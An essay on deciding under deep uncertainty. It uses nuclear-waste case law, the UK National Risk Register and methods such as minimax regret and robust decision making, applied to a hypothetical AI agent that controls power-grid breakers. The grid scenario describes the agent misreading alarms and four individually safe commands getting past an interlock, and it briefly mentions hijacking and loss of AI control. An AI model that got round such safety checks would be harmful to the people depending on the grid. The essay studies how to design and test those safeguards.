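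A dispute over nuclear waste is the best-known test of whether an agency may leave out a harm because it cannot assign the harm a probability. The owner of the Diablo Canyon power plant in California wanted to store up to 140 casks of spent fuel on the site. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to include terrorist attacks in its environmental review. The commission refused, partly because, it said, nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so any analysis would probably be meaningless. Its staff then published a 26-page assessment that found no significant impact.

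In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006), Judge Sidney Thomas rejected this reasoning for a federal appeals court. Analysts don't need the numerical probability of an attack to study how attackers might proceed, what weapons they might use, where the site is vulnerable and how much radioactive material could escape. The commission already did this kind of work. Since 1977 it had required nuclear plants to prepare for a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attack with a specified number of attackers and specified training, weapons and tactics. In 1983 it had also recommended using scenarios and expert judgment, expressed in numbers or words, for accidents with little data.

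The commission also argued that the group was really asking for a worst-case analysis, which the law no longer required. Thomas disagreed because the group wanted to know the range of an attack's likely effects, and a worst case is only the extreme end of such a range. An improbable event isn't necessarily the worst case, and a worst case can even be likely.

Under the decision, agencies could still leave out consequences that were "remote and highly speculative". The same court had earlier let the Air Force omit nuclear war from its review of an emergency communications network, because the link between building the network and starting a war was too weak. An agency had to look hard at a risk only if it was "not insignificant". Deciding whether a risk met that standard still required a judgment about likelihood, though a much coarser one than a probability.

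The court based that judgment on the commission's behaviour. After the attacks of September 2001, the commission had begun a "top to bottom" review of security at the sites it regulated, and the court could not reconcile the review with the claim that attacks were too remote to consider. The same test is useful for AI. If the grid operator has paid for an interlock to block dangerous commands, it evidently thinks the agent might issue one, so it can't reasonably leave that possibility out of its assessment.

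### What the commission did next, and where the rules stand

The plant's owner asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its brief, the Department of Justice asked, among other things, whether the commission had to study an attack when nobody could quantify the risk well enough for the result to be useful. The Court declined to take the case, so it did not answer that question.

The commission then wrote a supplement to its assessment. It concluded that even the most severe attacks it considered plausible would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, which is the annual limit for US nuclear workers, so it again found no significant impact. The group challenged the supplement and demanded a closed hearing where it could see the sensitive security information. Thomas's second opinion, *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), denied the petition.

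The first ruling did achieve something, because a critic cannot check the claim that a scenario is "too speculative to study", whereas an independent engineer could test a claim about 5 rem by recalculating it. The weakness was that outsiders could not see all the assumptions. AI companies will face the same difficulty if they publish the results of attack scenarios but leave out details that would help an attacker.

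The ruling also never applied nationwide. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes how another appeals court let the commission relicense the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey without considering a terrorist attack from the air. The 2006 decision still applied in the western states a decade later. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied it to the redevelopment of a Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had met its obligations.

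The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its regulations in 2025, including the requirement that agencies evaluate catastrophic impacts of low probability. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The rescission didn't overturn the 2006 decision, because that decision interpreted the Act itself, which remains in force. However, Congress amended the Act in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about the scope of a review. An agency that omitted a catastrophe of unquantified likelihood from its review today would probably have a better chance in court than the commission had.

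### The UK's reasonable worst cases

The British government uses scenarios and likelihoods together. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a confidential assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, and officials score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

A House of Lords committee examined this system in its report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). According to the report, each extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood or impact. Adding the two scores would therefore rank risks correctly, but only if the scores were right. The committee found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious acts, and an error of that size would change a score by at least one point. It concluded that the matrix "may be misleading and lead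 to a false sense of confidence".

It also criticised the two-year period that the likelihoods covered, because such a short period makes dealing with rare events look easier to postpone. Hilton, drawing partly on twelve interviews with civil servants, told the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment didn't sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

The committee wanted the government to look five years ahead, with a 15-year assessment for some risks, including unlikely ones. It also recommended several scenarios for any risk that could unfold in different ways. A second matrix would compare impact with vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the country is. The UK Government accepted many of the recommendations, and from 2023 the register assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years. A new Lords committee is examining national resilience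 and, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), must report by 30 November 2026.

### A good likelihood score with a bad scenario

The pandemic also showed that officials had underestimated the harm a new disease could do, a mistake that better probabilities would not have fixed. In the 2017 register, they rated both pandemic flu and new infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood, but they expected very different consequences. In their flu scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In their scenario for a new disease, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. COVID-19 was a new disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

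Using a single scenario per risk was therefore harmful here, because it led planners to expect that outbreaks of new diseases would be small. Three current or former government chief scientific advisers later suggested to the committee that officials use several scenarios. If the operator writes only about a forty-minute outage in a suburb, its managers may likewise come to assume that an agent's mistakes lead only to outages like that one.

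Stress tests had given the UK government some warning before COVID-19. In 2016, it ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic, and Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Cygnus showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Alice raised questions about quarantine, protective equipment and testing that became urgent in 2020. Finding these weaknesses did not require a probability. But the government didn't fully act on the lessons of Cygnus, and one participant blamed a "lack of will" while ministers were busy with Brexit. Leaving out probabilities keeps managers from using a low estimate as a reason to ignore a scenario, but it may not do much to make them act.

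### AI in the UK register

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that develops over the medium to long term. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including the use and capability of AI, and complements the register, which focuses on sudden events.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The next edition appeared on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reports that it added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and a range of cyber threats, at a time when AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

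AI is hard to classify as either a chronic or a sudden risk. An AI agent that controls switching on a power grid could black out a region within minutes, but the conditions for the blackout might build up over years as operators hand over control and engineers forget how to switch by hand. An assessor who classifies AI as a long-term trend may never write a scenario for the blackout itself.

Emergency planners may already be partly prepared for that afternoon. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives national or local power outages their own page, and a hospital's backup generator works the same way whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent cut the supply. The Lords committee wanted planners to concentrate on such consequences, which different causes share. Planners can do this useful work before anyone estimates the probability of an AI accident, but it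 only helps after the event and doesn't make the agent any less likely to open the wrong breaker.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues for preparing earlier for black swans, which are rare, extreme events that people fail to anticipate. He expects markets to neglect them because the harms would be spread across society rather than borne by AI developers, and he thinks proposed regulations focus too much on immediate harms. He therefore offers five principles for "algorithmic preparedness" to guide regulators in writing rules for catastrophes that have not happened. His concerns include the manipulation of public information and the destabilisation of political institutions. Scenarios seem particularly useful for harms like these, because it is hard even to define the event that a probability would refer to.

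### Vivid stories and perceived probability

Readers can still form an opinion about a scenario's likelihood when the likelihood field is left blank, and the scenario itself can influence that opinion. In a 1978 study by John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A manager who has just read two pages about a blackout may likewise overestimate its probability.

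Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the combination can't be more probable than the suspension.

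Suppose the operator's scenario has eight details, such as the temperature and the number of breakers, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it. Only about 17% of the blackouts the agent might cause would match all eight. Readers will therefore overestimate the scenario's chance of coming true if they treat it as a forecast, and they will overlook the other 83% of blackouts if they dismiss it because its details are improbable.

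People can also underestimate harms that are hard to imagine. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an unfamiliar disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. Most people who fill in forms find AI accidents hard to picture, so their starting estimates may be too low. A vivid scenario might partly correct this, but nobody can tell from the scenario whether the correction goes too far.

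Paul Schoemaker, who studies scenario planning, similarly argued in 1993 that planners could use people's weakness for detailed stories to counter their overconfidence about the future. That works only with several contrasting stories, since a single one may leave readers overconfident about a different future. The operator can also ask the expert panel for probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, so that the stories don't skew the estimates.

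### Where to spend the money

The more serious objection is that an organisation can't tell from unranked scenarios what to do first. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real decisions about trade-offs. Lord Rees, who sat on the Lords committee, made much the same point in a debate on its report. He wanted a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios were most probable, because the resources for precautions are limited (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

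Suppose the operator is considering two scenarios, one in which a hijacker controls the agent and one in which the agent misreads its alarms. Both would cause a $2 billion blackout, and the existing safeguards fail in both. Fixing either costs $400,000 a year, and the budget covers only one fix. To choose between them, the operator has to know which scenario is more probable, but not how probable either is. To decide whether even one fix is worth the money, it also has to judge whether that scenario has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

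The Lords committee's vulnerability matrix offers a partial answer. If the operator tests twelve scenarios and its safeguards hold in nine, it can concentrate on the other three. If it finds a repair that helps in all three, it doesn't need to rank them. But vulnerability alone is a poor guide to priorities. The operator has no defence against a meteorite hitting the control room, so a matrix without likelihoods would rank that near the top.

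Likelihood scores don't always make priorities clear either. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the committee that the 2020 register, which scored 38 risks, was not much of a guide to setting priorities. Scenarios are probably best used to find out which safeguards fail. The operator can then roughly compare likelihoods in the few cases where the choice depends on them.

### A scenario entry for the grid case

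The 2026 register includes a useful model, a cyberattack on a water company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the scenario. An attacker gets into the systems that run the company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control the equipment, a large population loses its water supply, recovery takes months, and some people die. The operator's entry could follow the same pattern and add the results of its own tests, which are invented here.

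| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| What happens | On a very hot afternoon, with one major line out for repair, the agent misreads a group of alarms and opens four breakers within 90 seconds. The region loses power for 30 hours. |
| What would have to be true | The agent can operate all four breakers without approval. The other lines are close to their limits. The engineer on duty is dealing with other alarms. |
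| Consequences | Two million people lose power. Water pumps and phone masts fail within hours. Several hundred people die, mostly from heat. |
| Did the safeguards hold? | The interlock did not: it let all four commands through, because each was safe by itself. Engineers reversed the commands in time in 6 of 20 drills. A mechanical limit of two breakers an hour prevented the blackout in every simulation, but it is not yet installed. |
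| Evidence | Strong for how the fault spreads. Weak for how often the agent misreads alarms. |
| Likelihood | Not assigned. |
| Action | Install the mechanical limit before the agent controls any breakers. Repeat the test after every update to the model. |

The interlock result is the most valuable. The operator had planned to test the interlock with 3,000 dangerous commands, and a perfect score would have lowered the estimated risk to 1 in 16,000 a year. But if the operator sent those commands one at a time, the test would not have revealed that four harmless-looking commands could add up to a dangerous one. Missing a route like this could make the causal model seriously wrong, and the engineers found it by asking how a particular afternoon might unfold.

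The entry also justifies the mechanical limit without much argument, if the limit is cheap. If the limit cost $5 million a year, the operator would have to judge whether the scenario's chance was above 1 in 400 a year, and the entry would not help with that judgment.

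## Choosing measures that work across a range of probabilities

The 1 in 400 figure for the mechanical limit is a break-even probability: if a blackout is less likely than that, the limit isn't worth its cost. The operator can calculate this figure without estimating how likely a blackout is, by dividing the limit's cost of $5 million a year by the $2 billion loss it would prevent.

Planners who use this approach ask for which probabilities of harm a proposed decision would be wrong, rather than how probable the harm is. They developed it for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes as when the people involved do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. People who cannot agree on one probability may still favour the same measure.

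### Break-even probabilities for the grid case

Suppose the operator now wants to use the agent on a much larger network, where it would save $40 million a year and a deadly blackout would cost $10 billion, including a value for the deaths. The operator can give the agent full autonomy, have an engineer confirm every command, or not deploy it. Confirmation costs $10 million a year in staff and slower switching, and stops 90% of the dangerous commands. If *p* is the annual chance of a blackout under full autonomy, the expected yields in millions of dollars a year are:

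| Option | Yield | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.11% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 40 − 10,000*p* | 39 | 29 | −60 | −260 | −1,460 |
| Human confirmation | 30 − 1,000*p* | 30 | 29 | 20 | 0 | −120 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full autonomy is best when *p* is below 0.11%, confirmation is best between 0.11% and 3%, and not deploying is best above 3%. The operator doesn't have to decide whether *p* is 0.3% or 1%, because confirmation is best at both values.

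The five experts on the operator's panel gave 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 20%. If those estimates also hold for the larger network, the first expert would narrowly favour full autonomy, the second and third would want confirmation, the fourth would be indifferent between confirmation and no deployment, and the fifth would oppose deployment. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200 but lead to only three actions, and only the fifth expert has a reason to oppose confirmation strongly.

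### Minimax regret

When its range of probabilities includes a break-even point, the operator still has to choose an option. One rule is minimax regret, which *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces to Abraham Wald in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1951. An option's regret at a given probability *p* is the yield of the best option at that *p* minus the option's own yield. Under this rule, the operator chooses the option whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

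Suppose the range runs from almost zero to some upper limit. These are the regrets at several values of *p*, in millions of dollars a year:

| Option | *p* near 0 | *p* = 3% | *p* = 7% | *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0 | 260 | 660 | 1,460 |
| Human confirmation | 10 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| No deployment | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that rejects the agent will regret it most if the agent was safe all along, because it gave up $40 million a year. An operator that chooses confirmation gives up $10 million a year if the agent was safe, and regrets its choice by 1,000*p* − 30 when *p* is above 3%. That reaches 40 when *p* is 7%. Confirmation therefore wins if the upper limit is below 7%, and no deployment wins if it is above. (Full autonomy wins only if the limit is below about 0.22%.)

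If the operator uses the 15% bound from its 20 event-free system-years as the limit, the rule is against deploying the agent. With a limit of 3%, the rule favours confirmation by a wide margin. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 43 event-free system-years to lower the bound to 7%, and it already has nearly half of them.

Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin. Under maximin, the operator would reject the agent for any limit above 3%, because maximin doesn't count the $40 million the operator might be giving up.

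### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best estimate could be before a decision has an unacceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, who developed the theory, defines an info-gap as the difference between what a decision maker knows and what she would need to know to decide responsibly. The decision maker first sets the result she must achieve, such as a minimum yield. The robustness of an option is then the largest error in the estimate at which the option still achieves that result. She doesn't need to specify a probability distribution or a worst case.

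The operator could use 0.05% a year as its best estimate, the rate at which investigators had traced past blackouts to older automated controls. At that value, full autonomy yields $35 million and confirmation yields $29.5 million. The operator can then calculate the highest *p* at which each option still yields as much as the operator needs.

| Required yield, $ million a year | Full autonomy works up to | Confirmation works up to |
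|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% (8 times the estimate) | 3% (60 times) |
| 20 | 0.2% (4 times) | 1% (20 times) |
| 32 | 0.08% (1.6 times) | Never |

Ben-Haim calls this kind of choice an innovation dilemma, because the option that looks better on the best estimate is also more uncertain. An operator that needs less than about $29 million a year should choose confirmation, which tolerates a larger error in the estimate. An operator that needs more has to choose full autonomy, which will meet its need only if the estimate is nearly right. If it needs the full $35 million, it has no room for error.

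Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap analysis, objects in *Review 2-2022* (2022) that it explores only the neighbourhood of the starting estimate, which under deep uncertainty may be "just a wild guess". An option can perform well near the estimate and fail badly elsewhere. He also argues that info-gap's robustness models are maximin models under another name, and that engineers had long used the same measure, the radius of stability, for small disturbances.

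The first objection has limited force in the grid case because yields fall steadily as *p* rises. If confirmation makes money at 3%, it also makes money at every lower value, so there are no hidden failures. But the multiples in the table could mislead a manager because they depend on the starting estimate. If the operator had started from the panel's median of 1%, confirmation would break even at 3 times the estimate instead of 60 times, though the agent would be no more dangerous. The operator should report the 3% and leave out the multiple. Sniedovich's objection is much more serious when several uncertain quantities interact, and an analyst then needs a method that searches the whole range.

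### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, or RDM, is such a method. Researchers at RAND developed it, and RAND uses it for water supply, energy and coastal protection. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), Robert Lempert, one of its main developers, presents it as a way to make better decisions, not better predictions. It has four main steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

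1. The people involved agree on their goals, the options to compare, the quantities they are unsure about, and a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer calculates how each option would do in a large number of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain quantities. Lempert gives the number of runs as thousands to millions.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions in which an option fails.
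4. They revise the options to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

RDM differs most from ordinary scenario writing in its third step, scenario discovery. Analysts use an algorithm to search for the conditions under which a policy fails, instead of inventing a few stories in advance. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines these conditions as combinations of inputs that cause the policy to miss its performance requirements. A useful description of these combinations covers most of the failures, includes few successes, and is short enough for a manager to remember.

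Suppose the operator is also unsure what a blackout would cost and what share of dangerous commands its engineers would approve by mistake. It varies *p* from 0.001% to 15%, the cost from $2 billion to $20 billion, and the share approved by mistake from 2% to 70%. In this simple model, the search would show that confirmation loses money whenever the product of the three exceeds $30 million. If *p* is 1% and a blackout costs $10 billion, confirmation loses money when engineers approve more than 30% of the dangerous commands.

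The operator can't measure *p*, but it can measure how often the engineers catch bad commands. It can add faulty test commands that would do no harm if run to their queue, and count how many they approve. People who have approved 500 correct commands in a row may not read the next one closely, so the assumption that they catch 90% needs testing.

For the fourth step, the operator might add its mechanical limit on breaker movements to human confirmation. If the limit costs $5 million a year and lets through 5% of the remaining risk, the combination yields 25 − 50*p* million dollars a year and makes money for any *p* below 50%. Over the range from almost zero to 15%, its largest regret is $15 million a year, compared with $40 million for no deployment. Under minimax regret, the operator would now deploy the agent, even with the 15% bound that ruled it out before. The operator also has much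 less need to know the probability, provided that the limit and the engineers don't fail for the same reason.

Minimax regret can also change its ranking of two options when a third is added, even though neither of the two has changed. With an upper limit of 5%, the rule ranked confirmation above no deployment until the combined option was added, then reversed the order. The reversal doesn't affect the choice while the combined option ranks first. But if that option became unavailable because the supplier of the mechanical limit went bankrupt, the operator should redo the calculation rather than move to the next option on its list.

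### Water planning in Lima

One well-documented use of RDM is in planning Lima's water supply. According to the World Bank, the city has about 9.8 million people and gets about 6 mm of precipitation a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan with 14 large infrastructure projects, but nobody could predict how rainfall, demand or the climate would change over the decades those projects would operate.

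The World Bank helped SEDAPAL test the plan against many possible futures, combining RDM with two related methods. *Robust decision-making in the water sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) reports that the utility could postpone lower-priority investments and decide on them later, when it had new information about climate and demand. The analysis also helped the utility win support from regulatory and budget agencies. Kalra and colleagues add that the work shifted attention towards pricing and managing demand, which traditional utilities find difficult. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organisation, puts the saving at more than $600 million on a $2.7 billion plan.

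These savings are measured against a plan, and we won't know for decades whether Lima's supply is reliable. The account also comes from people who did the work, since staff of the World Bank and SEDAPAL helped write Kalra and colleagues' report. Still, the utility made a large decision without first agreeing on a forecast, as the method is meant to allow.

### Adaptive plans with triggers

Postponing some projects made Lima's plan adaptive. An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, signposts to watch, and further actions that begin when a signpost reaches a trigger value set in advance. Planners usually identify the signposts by asking which assumptions would make the plan fail if they were false.

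The grid operator could start with human confirmation and the mechanical limit, and set these triggers:

| Signpost | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands that engineers approve | More than 20% in a month | Disconnect the agent from the breakers until the engineers' results improve |
| Dangerous commands from the agent that engineers reject | Any that would have blacked out the region | Stop and investigate |
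| The supplier's model | Any replacement | Return to simulation until the new model passes the same tests |
| Upper limit on *p* | Below 0.22% | Consider full autonomy |

The 20% trigger leaves a margin below 30%, the level at which confirmation alone would lose money if *p* is 1%. The operator needs a signpost that appears before a blackout. Confirmation helps because each command an engineer rejects is one the agent would have carried out under full autonomy. The operator therefore learns about *p* while exposing its customers to only a small part of the risk.

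The operator should set the triggers before it has any results. After a profitable year with no incidents, a manager could easily find reasons to dismiss a 22% approval rate as a fluke.

The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that maps such sequences of actions and the points at which each action stops meeting its goals. They say that research on which signals to monitor is still at an early stage, and they warn that a plan can be robust for one group and not for another. Here, the operator's shareholders would receive the $40 million a year, while the people who might die in a blackout are mostly its customers, who could reasonably want lower triggers.

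### Proposals for AI policy

So far, these methods appear only to have been proposed for AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, suggests that a consultancy or software developer build a model that generates tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports. Think tanks would use it to find out when their policies fail and prepare alternatives. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. *Rebooting AI Governance* also argues for such methods, on the grounds that AI policy has to deal with technology and society as one system.

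The LessWrong post mentions two problems with any such project. Companies and governments often keep AI developments secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. Also, if several think tanks adapt the same basic model, they may all overlook the same danger, whereas groups that plan separately tend to make different mistakes.

Academic proposals are more general. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments treat different classes of risk differently, change how their organisations work, and choose policies that would work in several plausible AI futures.

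*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a risky technology such as AI can protect itself with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation. The tax is set so that it hardly distorts the developer's decision to stop. If the developer becomes pessimistic enough to want to stop, the regulator would want that too, whatever the developer has learned. The quota limits the damage if the developer remains optimistic. This is a theorem about an idealised regulator, and a real one would first have to decide whether to count training runs, releases or something else as experiments.

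The UK government has come closest to using such methods. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the Government Office for Science issued five scenarios in July 2026. They cover the next four years and have the same purpose as its 2023 set. Officials could use thousands of simulated futures to find the exact conditions in which a policy fails, but they can't do this with five written scenarios.

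One obstacle is that RDM needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Water planners have models of rivers and reservoirs, but Jackson and colleagues describe most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as qualitative. An analyst could still run thousands of futures through a rough model, but anything the model left out would be missing from all of them.

### Does the range bring probability back in?

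These methods largely move the problem to the choice of range, because leaving out a value of *p* amounts to judging it too improbable to matter. The 15% limit in the grid case is a 95% bound. If the operator used a 75% bound instead, the same 20 event-free years would give a limit of 6.7%, and minimax regret would switch from no deployment to confirmation. The method does not determine which confidence level is right.

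The defence is that the operator only has to decide whether *p* could plausibly be above 7%, which takes much less precision than deciding whether it is 0.3% or 3%. With the mechanical limit, the operator doesn't need to decide even that, because the combined option has the smallest maximum regret for every upper limit above about 2%. RDM analysts can also leave the judgment until the end, when they show decision makers the conditions in which an option fails and ask whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about.

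The defence is much weaker for human extinction. If a project would earn $1 billion and each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 80 million. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the project would raise the risk of extinction by more or less than that.

The results also depend on the loss figures. If a blackout would cost $20 billion, confirmation stops being worthwhile at 1.5% instead of 3%, and the limit at which it is rejected under minimax regret falls from 7% to 3.5%. Two people who agree about the probability could therefore disagree about the decision because they value the deaths differently.

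### Extreme futures

Minimax regret depends only on the ends of the range. In the grid case, *p* = 15% can determine the choice even though four of the five experts consider 3% or less more likely. The same objection applies to any method that lets an analyst add a bizarre worst case. Replying to a reader of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the author accepts that the objection that scenarios are arbitrary is justified, and agrees that concentrating on extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. The author answers that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios, though these still involve judgment.

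RDM analysts often avoid the problem by counting the futures in which each option does well enough and choosing the one with the most. Suppose the operator accepts any regret up to $15 million a year. Confirmation meets that standard when *p* is below 4.5%, and no deployment meets it when *p* is above 1.5%. If the analyst spaces the futures evenly from 0 to 15%, confirmation is acceptable in 30% of them and no deployment in 90%. If she spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 15%, confirmation is acceptable in about 87% and no deployment in 24%.

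Counting futures reduces the influence of the extremes, but the spacing has the same effect as a set of probabilities. An analyst who uses this method should try both spacings. If they lead to different choices, as they do here, she should tell the decision maker and look for a better option, such as the mechanical limit.

### What an ordinary assessor can use

Most people who fill in impact assessments have no modelling team. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the lack of input probabilities as an advantage of RDM and the work of exploring many futures as a drawback. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that planners have mostly used adaptive pathways in large, well-funded national studies, such as the Dutch Delta Programme. They want more work on simpler versions for local planners. Ben-Haim offers a version of info-gap analysis that uses only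 words.

A project officer could do the calculation for the grid case's three options on one sheet of paper. For a system with no alternative safeguards, the break-even probability is the yearly benefit divided by the loss. For a safeguard, it is the yearly cost divided by the loss the safeguard would prevent. The benefit and the cost should already be in the project's business case, and the officer has to think about the loss anyway to fill in the severity field.

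A short form could therefore add four lines under the likelihood field. The operator's might read:

- **Break-even probability:** With human confirmation, the agent is worth using if the yearly chance of a blackout under full autonomy is below 3%.
- **Plausible range:** Almost zero to 15%, from 20 event-free system-years.
- **Option that depends least on the answer:** Confirmation plus a mechanical limit, which is worthwhile up to 50%.
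- **Trigger for review:** Engineers approve more than 20% of planted dangerous commands, or the supplier replaces the model.

The first line would also show when a form's likelihood bands are too wide for the decision. Probabilities of 2% and 4% are both "rare" on the Australian pilot form, but confirmation is worth having at 2% and loses money at 4%. An officer who ticks "rare" therefore hasn't said whether the operator should use the agent.
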